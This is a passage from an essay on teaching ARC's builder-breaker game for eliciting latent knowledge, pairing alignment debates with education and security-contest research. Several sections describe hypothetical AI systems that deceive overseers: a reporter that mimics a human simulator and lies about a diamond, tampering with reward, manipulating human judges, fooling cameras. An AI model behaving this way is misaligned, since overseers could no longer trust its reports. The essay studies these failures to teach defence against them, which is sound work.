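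This concession should not reassure a teacher much, because a class will play the game much as other people do. Demski was also defending his own version. Turner's objection still applies to ARC's, because its rule doesn't let the builder save a proposal by showing that a counterexample is unlikely. Demski also admitted to a bias against experiments, because he doesn't see how to generalise confidently from today's networks to highly capable ones. He compared it to working out what the landscape is like over the next hill by checking only this side.

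Demski and Turner never settled the diamond example. Demski thinks that, even before training, a large enough network contains small subnetworks that model the training process, as well as subnetworks that do what the developers want, and training has to distinguish between them. Turner expects the early updates to build simple things, like the edge detectors in image networks, and any model of the training process to come later. Demski replied that he would consider the problem of deceptive AI basically solved if a measure of simplicity could be trusted to rule out networks that model their training, but that nobody had made this argument work. Turner answered that he was claiming only that deception wouldn't come first, and that anyone could use the subnetwork argument against any loss function, even a perfect one. Demski didn't respond in the thread.

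This is a fairly good result for the game. Two people who had seemed to disagree about method found that they disagreed over a specific claim about neural networks, one that somebody could begin to test.

### Soares's doubt about concrete cases

Turner thinks players take too many imaginary dangers seriously, whereas Nate Soares thinks ARC's work on ELK leaves out the most important danger. In a July 2022 critique of several research programmes, Soares argues that an AI system's abilities will at some point suddenly start to work far outside the situations it trained on, and that its alignment won't carry over in the same way. He calls this the sharp left turn. When he discusses ELK, he argues with an imaginary version of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose ideas are similar to Christiano's. He warns that he may be misrepresenting people's plans.

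In the dialogue, developers train a reporter alongside the AI. A third system uses what the reporter reveals to bring out bad behaviour, which training then corrects. Soares raises two problems:

- The AI's new abilities may not come from gradient descent, just as people accumulated their technical knowledge in culture and not in their genes. Gradient descent might then be unable to correct the new misbehaviour quickly.
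- The reporter may lose track of the AI's concepts. Someone who scanned mammals' brains all through evolution might decode vision rather well, then be baffled when one species invented language and began to reason about topology.

A reporter that kept up would itself have to be very capable, and its makers would have to keep it honest through its own sharp left turn.

Christiano replied in a comment that ARC already looks for cases where abilities generalise far beyond training, such as an AI that follows longer chains of logic or keeps learning by trial and error after release. He listed four other ways an AI might gain abilities, including searching for good strategies internally and deploying new algorithms. He thought some of them posed real problems, but none looked fatal to ARC's plans. On the second point, he asked what the AI would be computing when the reporter lost track of it.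 Without that answer, he thought Soares seemed to be claiming only that ELK might be impossible to solve.

Soares and Christiano disagree about what should count as a counterexample. Soares describes no particular AI or bad reporter, so his objection would not count as a move in ARC's game. Wentworth argued that describing the problem concretely may itself be the hard part, in which case researchers who work only on concrete failures will never reach it. Christiano replied that cryptographers should fix a flaw that lets someone read two people's messages by impersonating each to the other, even if a sceptic objects that the real difficulty lies elsewhere. He accepted that ARC's method would have a problem if there were a good argument that plans will fail but no concrete story of the failure, though he didn't think he had seen such a case.

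In separate notes on Greenblatt's plans, Soares tried to state the disagreement precisely. He proposed that plans like Christiano's offer little hope if, for example, early AI systems can gain significant abilities outside their training by means other than more gradient descent. Soares reported that Greenblatt tentatively agreed and Christiano did not.

Even when one conceivable failure is enough to defeat it, a proposal can survive every counterexample the students think of and still be unsafe. A vague worry shouldn't defeat a proposal, but someone should write it down and try to make it concrete later.

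### When "could" sounds like "will"

Demski warns readers not to take the breaker's wireheading objection for a prediction. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI gets feedback only on the situation it is in. If it tampers with its reward signal, the signal will be high, so nothing it experiences can contradict the idea that its goal is a high number. Everitt and colleagues, whose work Demski describes, proposed having people also judge hypothetical situations, so that they can give a low score to one in which the AI has tampered. The breaker then describes an AI that manipulates those judges, still without either player having made a prediction.

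ARC wrote that the situations in its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice". In *My research methodology*, Christiano says that the kind of failure in the hacked-cameras story is pretty likely to happen eventually, but that it's far from certain and might take a long time. The story defeats the proposal whether or not his forecast is right.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake. Christiano's post originally called egregious misalignment an "extreme and somewhat strange" failure, meaning that good design should prevent it. One commenter feared that newcomers would think it happened only if somebody added unusual code, when the commenter and Christiano both believed it was the default result of optimising for almost anything. A second reader also found the phrase confusing, and Christiano changed it.

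Even players who don't mistake a counterexample for a forecast need probabilities to compare plans that both fail. Demski thinks a plan that relies on AI systems tampering with their reward is roughly as doomed as a plan that assumes they won't. Turner asked whether the two failures were equally probable, since the first plan seemed far worse to him. Under the worst-case rule, both plans fail and players can't say which is better. After each successful counterexample, an instructor could ask the breaker how likely she thinks it is. Her answer wouldn't change the result of the round, but it would remind everyone that the counterexample alone wasn't a forecast.

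### One plan under five standards

Suppose a plan is safe only if three independent assumptions hold, each 90% likely. The chance that all three hold is 0.9³, or about 0.73. A commenter on *My research methodology* suggested five increasingly strict standards, and this plan meets the first two.

| Standard | What satisfies the judge | Verdict on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | A story about how the plan works | Passes |
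| Typical case | A hard search for failures, after which failure still doesn't look like the most likely outcome | Passes, at 73% |
| Worst case | A hard search that turns up no plausible failure | Fails, since a 10% failure is plausible |
| Ordinary paranoia | A hard search that turns up no logically and physically possible failure | Fails |
| Security mindset | The same, plus a written argument from concrete premises that are each highly likely | Fails |

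Christiano didn't think the third and fourth were very different. He was happy for the failures under discussion to become less plausible over time, until even the most plausible one was obviously absurd. An instructor could tighten the standard in the same way over several weeks.

To defeat the plan under the worst-case rule, the breaker describes a world in which one of the assumptions is false. The builder can't prevent this by declaring the assumption part of the rules unless the breaker agrees that it is safe to rely on. Otherwise builders could assume away every objection. The students learn exactly what the plan depends on, but they can't tell whether a change has improved it. Suppose the builder finds three separate arguments for safety, each of which needs a different pair of the three assumptions. Any two assumptions are now enough, and the chance of success rises to about 0.97,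 but the breaker can still defeat the plan by imagining two of them failing together. Demski would raise the plan's safety margin from zero to 1, because it can now lose any one assumption and still have a sound argument left.

The figure of 0.73 is less exact than it looks. If each of the three assumptions is really 80% likely, the chance drops to 0.51. If they aren't independent, it could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, even if each is 90% likely. Demski warns that people can easily make a plan's safety margin look larger by accepting weaker arguments. Students also have to consider the alternative. A 27% chance of failure may be acceptable if the only other option is a plan with no safety measures, but Demski points out that someone with no training who must design a bridge by tomorrow should usually not deliver a design.

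Nobody seems to have compared classes taught under the two rules, so this advice is a matter of judgement. The worst-case rule probably suits beginners working on ELK, who have no basis for putting 90% rather than 60% on a claim about neural networks but can check whether a counterexample is consistent. It also suits people who want to do theoretical research like ARC's. It works badly in workshops on preventing AI disaster as a whole, because anybody can imagine a country breaking a treaty, so every plan fails and participants learn nothing from the failure.

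The probabilistic rule suits people who have trained models, since they can make better estimates and can sometimes test an assumption the same day. It also suits officials and managers who will have to choose between imperfect plans. Both groups should state their assumptions before giving any numbers, as Demski asks of his builder. Otherwise the builder can end the round by calling any counterexample unlikely.

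## Playing first or reading first: what studies of teaching show

An instructor who has settled on a standard still has to decide whether students should play before they read, after they read, or not at all. Playing takes much more time than reading. A student can read a short summary of the ELK report in ten minutes, while beginners seem to need 20 to 40 hours to make one good move of their own.

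Nobody appears to have published a trial that tests whether playing builder-breaker rounds teaches people more than reading about them. Such a trial would have two similar groups spend equal time playing or reading, then give both a problem they hadn't seen. ARC's contest had no comparison group, so the nearest controlled evidence comes from other subjects, mostly university science and school mathematics, and instructors have to judge how much of it applies to builder-breaker exercises.

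Suppose a teacher wants students to understand why it doesn't help to have the vault's operator label her own tricks. Students who read a summary learn that the reporter may imitate an ideal viewer, who is still only human. Students who read the full round also see why the proposal looked promising and how the breaker improved the bad reporter in response. Students who play get only the proposal, and have to find the counterexample themselves before they learn whether it works. Researchers rarely compare exactly these activities, so it is easy to cite a result for a choice it doesn't address.

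### Active classes and lectures

The largest body of evidence compares traditional lectures with classes that include at least some active learning, meaning activities or discussion in class, often in groups. *Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics* (Freeman, Eddy and colleagues, 2014) pooled 225 such studies of undergraduate courses. In 158 of them, both groups took the same test or an equivalent one, and the active classes scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on average, enough to move a student from the middle of a lecture class to the 68th percentile. The other 67 studies recorded how many students failed, which usually meant getting a D or an F or withdrawing. About 34% failed in the lecture courses and 22% in the active ones.

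The result doesn't seem to depend on weak studies. In the 16 comparisons where researchers assigned students at random or had them switch between the two kinds of class, the gain was 0.51, about the same as in the rest. The gain was larger in classes of 50 or fewer, which is the size of most alignment workshops. It was also larger on concept inventories, which are tests designed to reveal common misconceptions, than on ordinary exams. Students new to ELK often have misconceptions that such a test could catch, for example that a reporter with no errors in training must be honest.

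But Freeman and colleagues compared activity with lectures, in which students did little except take notes. Unlike a student in a lecture, a reader can slow down, go back and stop to think. Their result is a good reason to replace a talk about ELK with an activity, but a much weaker reason to replace the ELK report itself. "Active learning" also covered everything from a few quiz questions, taking 10–15% of class time, to courses with no lectures. They didn't have the data to work out which activities helped most or how much activity was enough, so a talk that stops now and then for a question might do as well as an afternoon of rounds. The instructors had also volunteered to teach this way, and others might see smaller gains.

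A much smaller trial comes closer to comparing playing a round with hearing about one. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, randomly assigned tutorial groups to two versions of a statistics workshop. In one, students took part in a computer experiment and analysed their own class's data. In the other, the teacher described the experiment and students analysed a ready-made data set. Students who took part showed more knowledge and confidence but didn't rate the workshop more highly. Only 39 students filled in the questionnaire, so the trial is weak evidence on its own. It is still useful because both groups did the analysis, and the versions differed mainly in whether students had taken part in the experiment.

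### Feeling that one has learned

Students can be wrong about how much they are learning. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, tested this in large introductory physics courses. They randomly assigned students to an active class or to a lecture by an experienced, highly rated instructor. Both groups got the same content and handouts, and the instructor did not try to persuade them that either method was better. The experiment came after 11 weeks of ordinary teaching, and the groups then swapped, so every student had both kinds of class (*Study shows students in 'active learning' classrooms*, 2019). Students in the active class learned more but felt they had learned less.

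Louis Deslauriers, who led the work, told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that actual learning and the feeling of learning were "strongly anticorrelated". He thinks a very good lecturer leaves people feeling that they have understood, though they remember little of it an hour later. According to the Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, students interviewed afterwards found the active classes disjointed, disliked the frequent switches between group work and the instructor's feedback, and worried that nobody would correct their errors.

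A builder-breaker session can prompt all of these complaints. The last is often justified, since two beginners can easily agree on a counterexample that doesn't work. Poor ratings after a first session don't prove that it failed. Good ratings can also mislead, because participants who call a workshop fascinating may have enjoyed the argument without getting better at finding flaws in proposals.

Students don't always underrate active classes. In a randomised trial reported in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they had learned more in the active session than in the lecture. The researchers suggest that these students may have judged their own learning more accurately because they already had a degree and a year of medical school. Many people who come to alignment workshops are also graduates, so they may react more like the medical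 students than like first-year physics students.

How the instructor runs the activities also seems to matter. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a survey in which 77% of students in classes with little group activity said they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it. The researchers attribute some of the students' negative impression to what the instructor did. The dislike may also fade. Deslauriers says that overall course evaluations rose in all the Harvard courses that he and his colleagues converted to active learning.

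### Trying a problem before the lesson

The best support for playing first comes from research on productive failure. In this method, students try several approaches to a problem they don't yet have the tools to solve, and the teacher then teaches the standard solution by comparing it with their attempts. Before a lesson on variance, for example, a class might get two archers' scores and have to invent a measure of who is more consistent. Most of their measures will have faults, which the teacher can use to explain why the usual formula looks as it does. The attempt may help because students recall what they already know and notice where it falls short, so they have a question in mind when the explanation comes.

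Across 53 studies with 166 comparisons, students who tried problems before the lesson scored 0.36 standard deviations higher than students who had the lesson first. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.20 to 0.51. The tests measured understanding of the concept and transfer, the ability to use it on a problem the students hadn't practised. A gain of 0.36 would move a student from the middle of the class to the 64th percentile. For simply carrying out a procedure, the order made no difference. (A method that uses only the statistically significant results puts the true effect at 0.87, but the lower figure draws on all the comparisons and is safer to quote.)

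The method in these studies closely resembles builder-breaker, since students propose something, watch it fail, and find out why. But both groups tried problems and had a lesson, and only the order differed. The result therefore supports playing before reading, not playing instead of reading. An instructor who ends the session after the last round leaves out the half of the method in which students learn the right answer.

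The benefit was larger when the teacher built the lesson on the students' own attempts and discussed these with the class, and when students worked in groups and came up with more than one solution. In studies lasting only a few hours, however, lessons with more of these features had smaller gains, and students did better if they tried the problem alone. Most builder-breaker workshops last an hour or two, so it seems sensible to have each student write down a counterexample alone before discussing it with others.

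Some findings are less encouraging for the builder-breaker game. About three-quarters of the comparisons came from mathematics and physics. For general skills, such as designing a fair test by changing one thing at a time, students did slightly better if they had the lesson first. One explanation is that a student exploring such a task gets no feedback showing which of her actions are mistakes, whereas a student whose formula gives a silly answer can see that something is wrong. People hope the game will teach general skills too, such as stating assumptions and judging which ideas are promising. The breaker can point out mistakes, but only if he is good enough to spot them. Other experiments suggest that trying first helps less as the material gets more complicated, so it may help less with ELK.

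In about half of the comparisons, researchers gave whole classes one order or the other, and the classes also differed in other ways, such as having different teachers. The stricter experiments showed a somewhat smaller benefit, though the difference could have been due to chance. Sweller, Kirschner and Clark (2007), in *Why Minimally Guided Teaching Techniques Do Not Work*, argue that a proper test must be randomised and change one variable at a time. There is less evidence from computing, which is closer to machine learning than most of the subjects studied. Suriyaarachchi, Denny and Nanayakkara, who tried the method with beginners learning Python, refer to its "infancy" in computing education, according to *Productive Failure*, a blog post about their 2025 paper.

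### Why beginners may need an explanation first

Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006), in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, argue against leaving beginners to discover things for themselves. Their argument depends on working memory, which holds whatever a person is consciously thinking about. It can hold perhaps four to seven new items, and perhaps only two or three if the person has to do something with them. These limits disappear for anything already stored in long-term memory. A beginner's search for a solution uses up her working memory and leaves none for learning. Kirschner and colleagues point out that people can search for a long time and remember almost nothing useful afterwards.

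A newcomer who tries to break an ELK proposal has to keep track of the predictor, the reporter, the direct translator, the human simulator and the rule about what counts as a counterexample. If all five are new to her, that is more than she can handle, which may partly explain why contest entrants spent so much time on the set-up.

Kirschner and colleagues also cite the finding that chess experts who glance at a position from a real game can reproduce it far better than novices can, but do no better than novices when the pieces are placed at random. Experts play well largely because they remember a huge number of positions. A good breaker may likewise rely on remembered examples. Someone who has read the early rounds will quickly suspect a human simulator in the next proposal for better labels. Reading rounds probably builds this knowledge faster than inventing them, since a beginner may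 spend an hour on one counterexample.

Kirschner and colleagues also think it is a mistake to assume that novices should learn a subject by copying how experts practise it, because experts rely on knowledge they have gathered over years. This objection applies to the builder-breaker game, which Christiano adopted as a way of doing research. His success with it is weak evidence that somebody who has never trained a network should start there.

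But they are criticizing teaching with very little guidance, and a builder-breaker session can offer a lot of it. The instructor can explain the rules, choose the proposal, and have a good counterexample ready when students get stuck. The important question may be how much help to give, which Lee and Anderson (2013) discuss in *Student Learning* as the "assistance dilemma". Too much help can spare students the effort that makes them remember, because some difficulties slow learning at first but improve it later.

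Studies of medical students and trainee teachers partly answer this question. *Facilitating Diagnostic Competences in Higher Education* (Chernikova, Heitzmann and colleagues, 2019) combined 35 studies of these students learning to diagnose a patient's illness or a pupil's difficulties. Diagnosis is closer to the breaker's job than learning about variance is, because the student has to suggest what might be wrong in a particular case and decide whether the evidence fits. Support from the instructor improved diagnosis by 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.56). Working on problems helped both beginners and advanced students, which doesn't fit well with the view that beginners should avoid them. But beginners did better with close guidance, and advanced students did better with support that let them direct their own work.

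Chernikova and colleagues count assigning roles as a kind of support, because a student with a limited role has less to think about at once. The builder-breaker game assigns roles by default, so a beginner can attack a plan without having to defend one of her own.

### Who counts as a beginner

Help that works well for beginners becomes less useful as they learn more, and can eventually hold them back. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. Chernikova and colleagues note that worked examples, in which students follow a complete solution step by step, are usually very effective for beginners, while researchers have found weaker and even negative effects for intermediate students. *Self-explanation in the domain of statistics* (Leppink, 2012) compared four ways of learning statistics, one of which was only reading, among students who knew little of the subject and students who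 knew more. It also found an expertise reversal.

The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* uses "expertise" to mean what a learner knows about the specific task, whatever her professional standing. An engineer with seven years' experience in machine learning is therefore a beginner at ELK until she understands what the reporter is for. A philosophy student who has spent a weekend arguing about human simulators may be past that stage, even if she has never written any code. An instructor can check a learner's level by asking why a reporter that makes no mistakes in training might still lie. Anyone who can answer properly has much less need of a worked round.

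### Reading other people's failures

The ELK report is an unusual worked example because every proposal in it fails. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combines 177 results from 42 papers in which some students studied other people's wrong solutions while others studied correct ones or solved problems themselves. Students who studied wrong solutions did only 0.136 standard deviations better, which would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 55th percentile. The benefit was larger when somebody explained the error or students had to explain it themselves.

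These findings are mildly good news for an instructor who assigns only the report. Reading about failures seems to be no worse than the alternatives, on average, and the report explains each failure at length. An instructor can improve on plain reading with very little extra work by hiding the breaker's reply until students have written down why the proposal fails.

Each body of evidence bears on a different choice that a teacher might face:

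| Evidence | What researchers compared | Nearest choice for a builder-breaker teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Freeman and colleagues | Classes with some activity, and lectures | Playing rounds, or hearing a talk about them |
| Allen and Baughman | Taking part in an experiment, and hearing about it | Playing a round, or having someone describe it |
| The 53 studies of trying first | A problem before the lesson, and a problem after it | Playing before reading, or after |
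| Alemdag and colleagues | Studying other people's mistakes, and studying correct solutions or solving problems | Reading failed rounds, or playing |
| Chernikova and colleagues | Kinds of support for students learning to diagnose | How much help to give a new breaker |

None of these studies compares a summary with the full rounds. The best argument for the full rounds is indirect. Students learn more from a mistake when they get an explanation of it, and a summary usually leaves out most of the explanation.

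### Problems without known answers

In all these studies, the teacher knew the answers and could mark a test. The alignment problem as a whole has no known answer, but parts of it do. Under ARC's rules, for example, the human simulator defeats the proposal to train only on easy cases, and a student who can't see why has misunderstood something. The other early rounds also have known answers, so an instructor can teach these rounds much as she would teach variance, and the evidence above should apply fairly well.

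The later rounds are less settled, so a student who disagrees with one of their counterexamples may be right. In a workshop on preventing an AI disaster, there may be nothing settled to teach at the end, and students who failed to find a good plan may leave with only a failed one. Productive failure depends on the lesson that follows, and nobody knows whether it works when the teacher can't give that lesson.

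The studies also measured something narrower than what people want from the game. Researchers typically tested whether students could use variance on a new set of numbers. The equivalent for the game would be to test whether students can find the human simulator in a proposal they haven't seen. Experiments that last hours or days can't show whether students would also become better judges of research directions.

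### What to do first

For beginners, the evidence favours an explanation, then an attempt, then another explanation. The instructor describes the vault, the predictor and the reporter, and students read the whole first round, including the counterexample. She asks them to explain in their own words why the counterexample works, then gives them the second proposal with the breaker's reply hidden. Each student tries to break the proposal alone, then compares ideas with a partner before everyone reads the reply. The instructor uses the students' attempts, including the failed ones, to explain the reply. She can give less help in each later round and let students propose repairs once they can recognise a bad reporter.

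The beginners read a complete round before they try anything, even though there is experimental evidence for trying first. The students in those experiments could understand the problem and make several attempts at it, but someone who has just heard of ELK often can't make a legal move at all. One worked round should be enough for her to understand the problem and attempt it, and it doesn't give away the later rounds. The second round is a good place to start, because its counterexample is a small change to the first one.

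People who already know the set-up should make their own move before reading. They can attempt a proposal or a counterexample from one of the later rounds and then compare it with what ARC wrote. Rereading the early rounds would waste their time and might do some harm. Engineers who are new to ELK need the vocabulary and the first round like everyone else, though they will probably get through them faster.

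The wider versions of the game need more reading beforehand, because newcomers often have no proposals to write down. They should read short descriptions of several proposals and a worked attack on one of them before they start their own game tree.

An instructor who runs short of time should run fewer rounds and keep the explanation after each one. One round that students attempt, read about and discuss fits the evidence better than four they only play. A good summary is probably enough for students who need only the conclusions, such as those deciding whether to fund this sort of research.

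## Choosing an opponent: a peer, the instructor, oneself or a language model

After studying a round or two of ELK, a student needs someone to attack her own proposals. ARC's researchers wrote both the builder's and the breaker's parts themselves, while workshops have mostly had participants attack each other's plans. The choice of opponent matters because the builder learns from the counterexamples, and a breaker who shares all her beliefs won't find many. Nobody seems to have compared opponents in alignment classes, but teachers of computer security have run a similar game with hundreds of players and recorded who found which flaws.

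### Building and breaking software

Security researchers at the University of Maryland began holding contests called Build It, Break It, Fix It in 2014. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019) analyses three contests from 2015 and 2016, with 156 teams in all. Most players had just finished a series of online security courses, and they had been programming for nine or ten years on average.

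Each contest had three phases of about two weeks. In the first, teams wrote software to a published specification, such as programs for a cash machine and a bank that exchange messages over a network where an attacker can read and alter everything. In the second, teams looked for flaws in the source code of the other teams' programs. In the third, the builders fixed the flaws the breakers had found.

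A breaker had to submit a test that demonstrated the flaw. Suppose the cash machine encrypts the message "pay $100 into Bob's account" but doesn't mark it as single-use. An attacker who can't read the message can still record it and send it again, and the bank pays Bob twice. The organisers' software then runs the same customer commands on a correct version of the bank with no attacker present. The final balances differ, so the software accepts the test. An alignment class has no such software, so its players have to agree among themselves whether a counterexample works.

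Such a judge was badly needed. In the first contest, 68 teams submitted 24,796 tests, and the software rejected 15,314 of them, about 62%. Some were probably careless or speculative, but the contestants were mostly experienced programmers with the source code in front of them. At least as large a share of beginners' attacks on an ELK proposal are probably wrong, and often nobody is there to reject them.

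Builders and breakers had separate scores and prizes. Builders earned up to 50 points for each test of correctness or speed. They lost 25 points for every ordinary error that the breakers found, 50 for a crash that corrupted memory and 100 for a security flaw. Breakers gained the same amounts, but teams that found the same flaw split the points, so four teams that found the same security flaw got 25 each. Splitting the points gave breakers a reason to look for flaws that others would miss. The scoring also rewarded breakers for work that brings little credit elsewhere, where pointing out the flaw in yet another bad idea mostly annoys the person who proposed it.

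Scoring can also distort play. A quirk in the third contest's rules let breakers present ordinary errors as security flaws, which earned four times as many points, and the organisers noticed only after the contest ended. ARC's advice to look for cases where "you get what you train for" applies to designing a scoring system for students.

### Who found the flaws

Programs written in C or C++ were about 11 times as likely to have a reported security flaw as programs in languages such as Java or Go, which catch more of the programmer's mistakes automatically. The estimate is rough, and the data would fit anything from 2 to 50 times. Before the attacks began, the C and C++ teams had scored over 100 points more, mostly because their programs ran faster, so without breakers they would have looked like the best builders.

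Teams that had built a program good enough to qualify found about four more security flaws than other teams. This is weak evidence that every breaker should build first, because the confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 7.92 flaws and nobody assigned teams to build or not to build. Of the 141 breaking teams, 115 had qualified as builders, 18 had tried and failed, and only 8 had not tried. The comparison is therefore mainly between successful and unsuccessful builders, and better programmers may just be better at both building and breaking. Still, it is sensible to let every student play both roles, because a builder learns which step of her own plan she was tempted to skip.

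Larger teams also found more security flaws, about 1.2 more for each extra member. Parker and colleagues think this is because people can divide up the code reading. Teams that used automatic bug-finding tools had no clear advantage, since the tools detect generic faults such as crashes, and most of the important flaws came from bad design.

Design flaws were also harder for other teams to exploit. In *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020) spent six months examining 94 of the contest programs and found 182 distinct vulnerabilities. Slips, in which a team knew what to do but mistyped or forgot a step, appeared in 21% of the programs, and misunderstandings of security in 78%. For example, one team protected each log entry against alteration but not the log as a whole, so an attacker could delete, copy or reorder entries.

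Rival teams exploited 97% of the slips but only 71% of the vulnerabilities that came from misunderstanding. The two researchers who reviewed the programs by hand found 42 vulnerabilities, nearly a quarter of the total, that no team had exploited, even though an average of 27 teams per contest had examined each program. The rules counted only flaws that a team could demonstrate, so teams may have noticed some of the 42 but failed to write a working attack. Votipka and colleagues judged 35% of the conceptual vulnerabilities difficult to exploit.

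The builder-breaker game is almost entirely about conceptual errors, and peers often share a misconception, which is discouraging for a class that relies on them as opponents. An instructor can help by assigning several students to break the same proposal and checking the proposals they fail to break.

In the repair phase, fixes covered only 23% of the accepted reports in the first contest, 38% in the second and 45% in the third, and many teams fixed nothing. The organisers spread the prize money beyond the top teams, but this made no difference. Parker and colleagues point to a similar contest in which builders kept losing points as long as a flaw stayed open, which seems to have worked better. Students in an alignment class will also tend to stop once the breaker has won, so the instructor should require a repair before anyone starts a new proposal.

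### Arguing for a side

The security contests tested players' skill and not whether arguing helps people learn. Education researchers have studied this with a method called constructive controversy. Johnson, Johnson and Smith (2000), in *Constructive Controversy*, describe how it works. The teacher puts students in groups of four and gives one pair the case for a claim, such as that breaking the law can be good for a democracy, and the other pair the case against. Then:

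1. Each pair researches its side and prepares the best case it can.
2. The pairs present their cases to each other.
3. They attack the other side's reasoning and defend their own.
4. They swap sides and argue the opposite case, adding new facts if they can.
5. They drop both sides and write a joint report that takes the best from each. Every student then sits a test on both positions.

Johnson and colleagues pooled the available studies and found that students taught this way scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on achievement than students who worked alone, 0.68 higher than students in groups that avoided disagreement and compromised quickly, and 0.40 higher than students who held a debate with a judge and a winner. The last difference would move a student from the middle of the debating class to about the 66th percentile. *Can conflict be constructive?* (1981), an early experiment with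 sixth-graders, found that students in the controversy groups also looked for more information and remembered more than students who avoided disagreement or worked alone.

The people who invented the method also pooled the studies, many of which concerned questions with two reasonable sides, so these figures are probably too high for alignment. The advantage over debate is the most useful figure here, because both methods make students argue for a side, but only controversy makes them change sides and then work out an answer together. A builder-breaker session in which the instructor announces winners is much like a debate. It becomes more like a controversy if the players swap roles on the same proposal and write the repair jointly. Swapping roles between proposals doesn't have quite the same effect, because the builder never has to attack the plan she has just defended.

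### Breakers who don't mean it

Management researchers have tried two other ways to create disagreement in groups that lack it. In devil's advocacy, somebody criticises the group's plan. In dialectical inquiry, some members build a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the group debates the two. ARC's breaker is a devil's advocate, because she doesn't need a plan of her own.

Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, write that earlier research shows groups do better with either devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry than when they rely on an expert and nobody argues. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared the two methods in 25 groups working on a complicated planning task. The devil's advocacy groups stated better assumptions but took longer to finish. This is a point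 in favour of ARC's version, which is meant, among other things, to teach students to state assumptions. The sample was small, though, and the participants were planning, not looking for ways an AI system might deceive people.

Disagreement can also harm relationships within a group. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but their members had more ill feeling toward each other, which could make it harder to carry out their decisions. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that the benefit of early disagreement disappears quickly as conflict becomes more intense. If a classmate gloats over breaking a student's first proposal, the student may not offer a second one.

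Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, has a more basic doubt about devil's advocates, which is that people can tell they are pretending. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read scripted arguments that seemed to come from other people. Two of these supposed people agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some sessions a third argued for a high award, and was presented either as giving his real opinion or as playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. His arguments were the same in both cases. Afterwards participants listed their thoughts, and the researchers counted how many were the participants' own and how many repeated somebody else's.

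In Nemeth's earlier study comparing the two kinds of dissent, people who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for the view they already held. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then tested whether it helped to know what the advocate really believed. It compared a sincere dissenter with three advocates: one whose own view matched the assigned one, one whose view was the opposite, and one whose view nobody knew. This time the measures were the number and quality of people's solutions, and the sincere dissenter did better than all three advocates. Nemeth explains in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that one person who challenges a majority frees the others to think, even if that person is wrong.

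Experiments on real disagreement suggest the same. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. No member knew enough to identify the best candidate alone, so the group had to pool its information. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favourite hardly ever chose the best candidate, and initial disagreement improved the results.

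These findings raise a doubt about the builder-breaker game, in which one player is assigned to object. If Nemeth is right, a builder facing an assigned breaker may leave with more arguments for her plan and little understanding of its weakness. But the experiments dealt with matters of judgement, such as the size of an award, where people have to decide how seriously to take a view. A counterexample to an ELK proposal requires less trust in the person who offers it. If the breaker describes a reporter that fits all the training data and lies about the diamond, the counterexample holds even if he secretly likes the proposal. Sincerity probably matters more in the wider workshops, where players argue about whether a treaty would hold.

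An instructor can easily find sincere opponents by asking students, before assigning roles, to write down whether they expect the proposal to work and why. The instructor gives the breaker's role to students who doubt it and the builder's role to one who believes in it. If everyone likes the proposal, somebody will have to play devil's advocate, which is still better than no opposition.

### What the builder does with a counterexample

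People find ways to avoid learning even from mathematical counterexamples that nobody can dispute. In *Proofs and Refutations*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos imagines a teacher and his pupils discussing solid shapes. They start from the rule that the number of corners minus edges plus faces is always 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Then a pupil suggests a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, which has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

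One way to save the rule is to say that the hollow cube isn't a proper solid, so it doesn't count. Another is to limit the rule to shapes that seem safe, such as those with no dents. A third is to find the step in the proof that fails. The teacher's proof removes one face and stretches the rest of the surface out flat. That works for an ordinary cube but not for the hollow one, because it has two separate surfaces. The pupils have now learned from the counterexample exactly which condition the rule depends on.

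Builders in the vault game have the same choices. Declaring that hacked cameras are outside the rules is like excluding the hollow cube, and limiting the proposal to vaults with simple cameras is like retreating to safe shapes. It is more useful for the builder to identify the step in her argument that the hacked camera defeats, which is her assumption that people who like the footage would also like what really happened. An opponent who only says "that fails" lets her choose the easiest reply, so a better opponent asks which sentence of her argument is false and has her answer before she changes the plan. A student playing alone can ask herself the same question, but it is much easier to skip.

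An instructor could use the hollow cube as a ten-minute warm-up. Students can check this counterexample by counting, so they can practise replying to counterexamples before they have to judge whether one is valid.

### Language models as breakers and tutors

In 2026 George Washington University (GWU) adapted the security contest for a summer institute that trains computer science and cybersecurity teachers. In this version AI agents write, attack and repair the code. *Faculty Development Summer Institute 2026* (2026) contains the instructions for the exercise, which GWU scheduled for 12 June.

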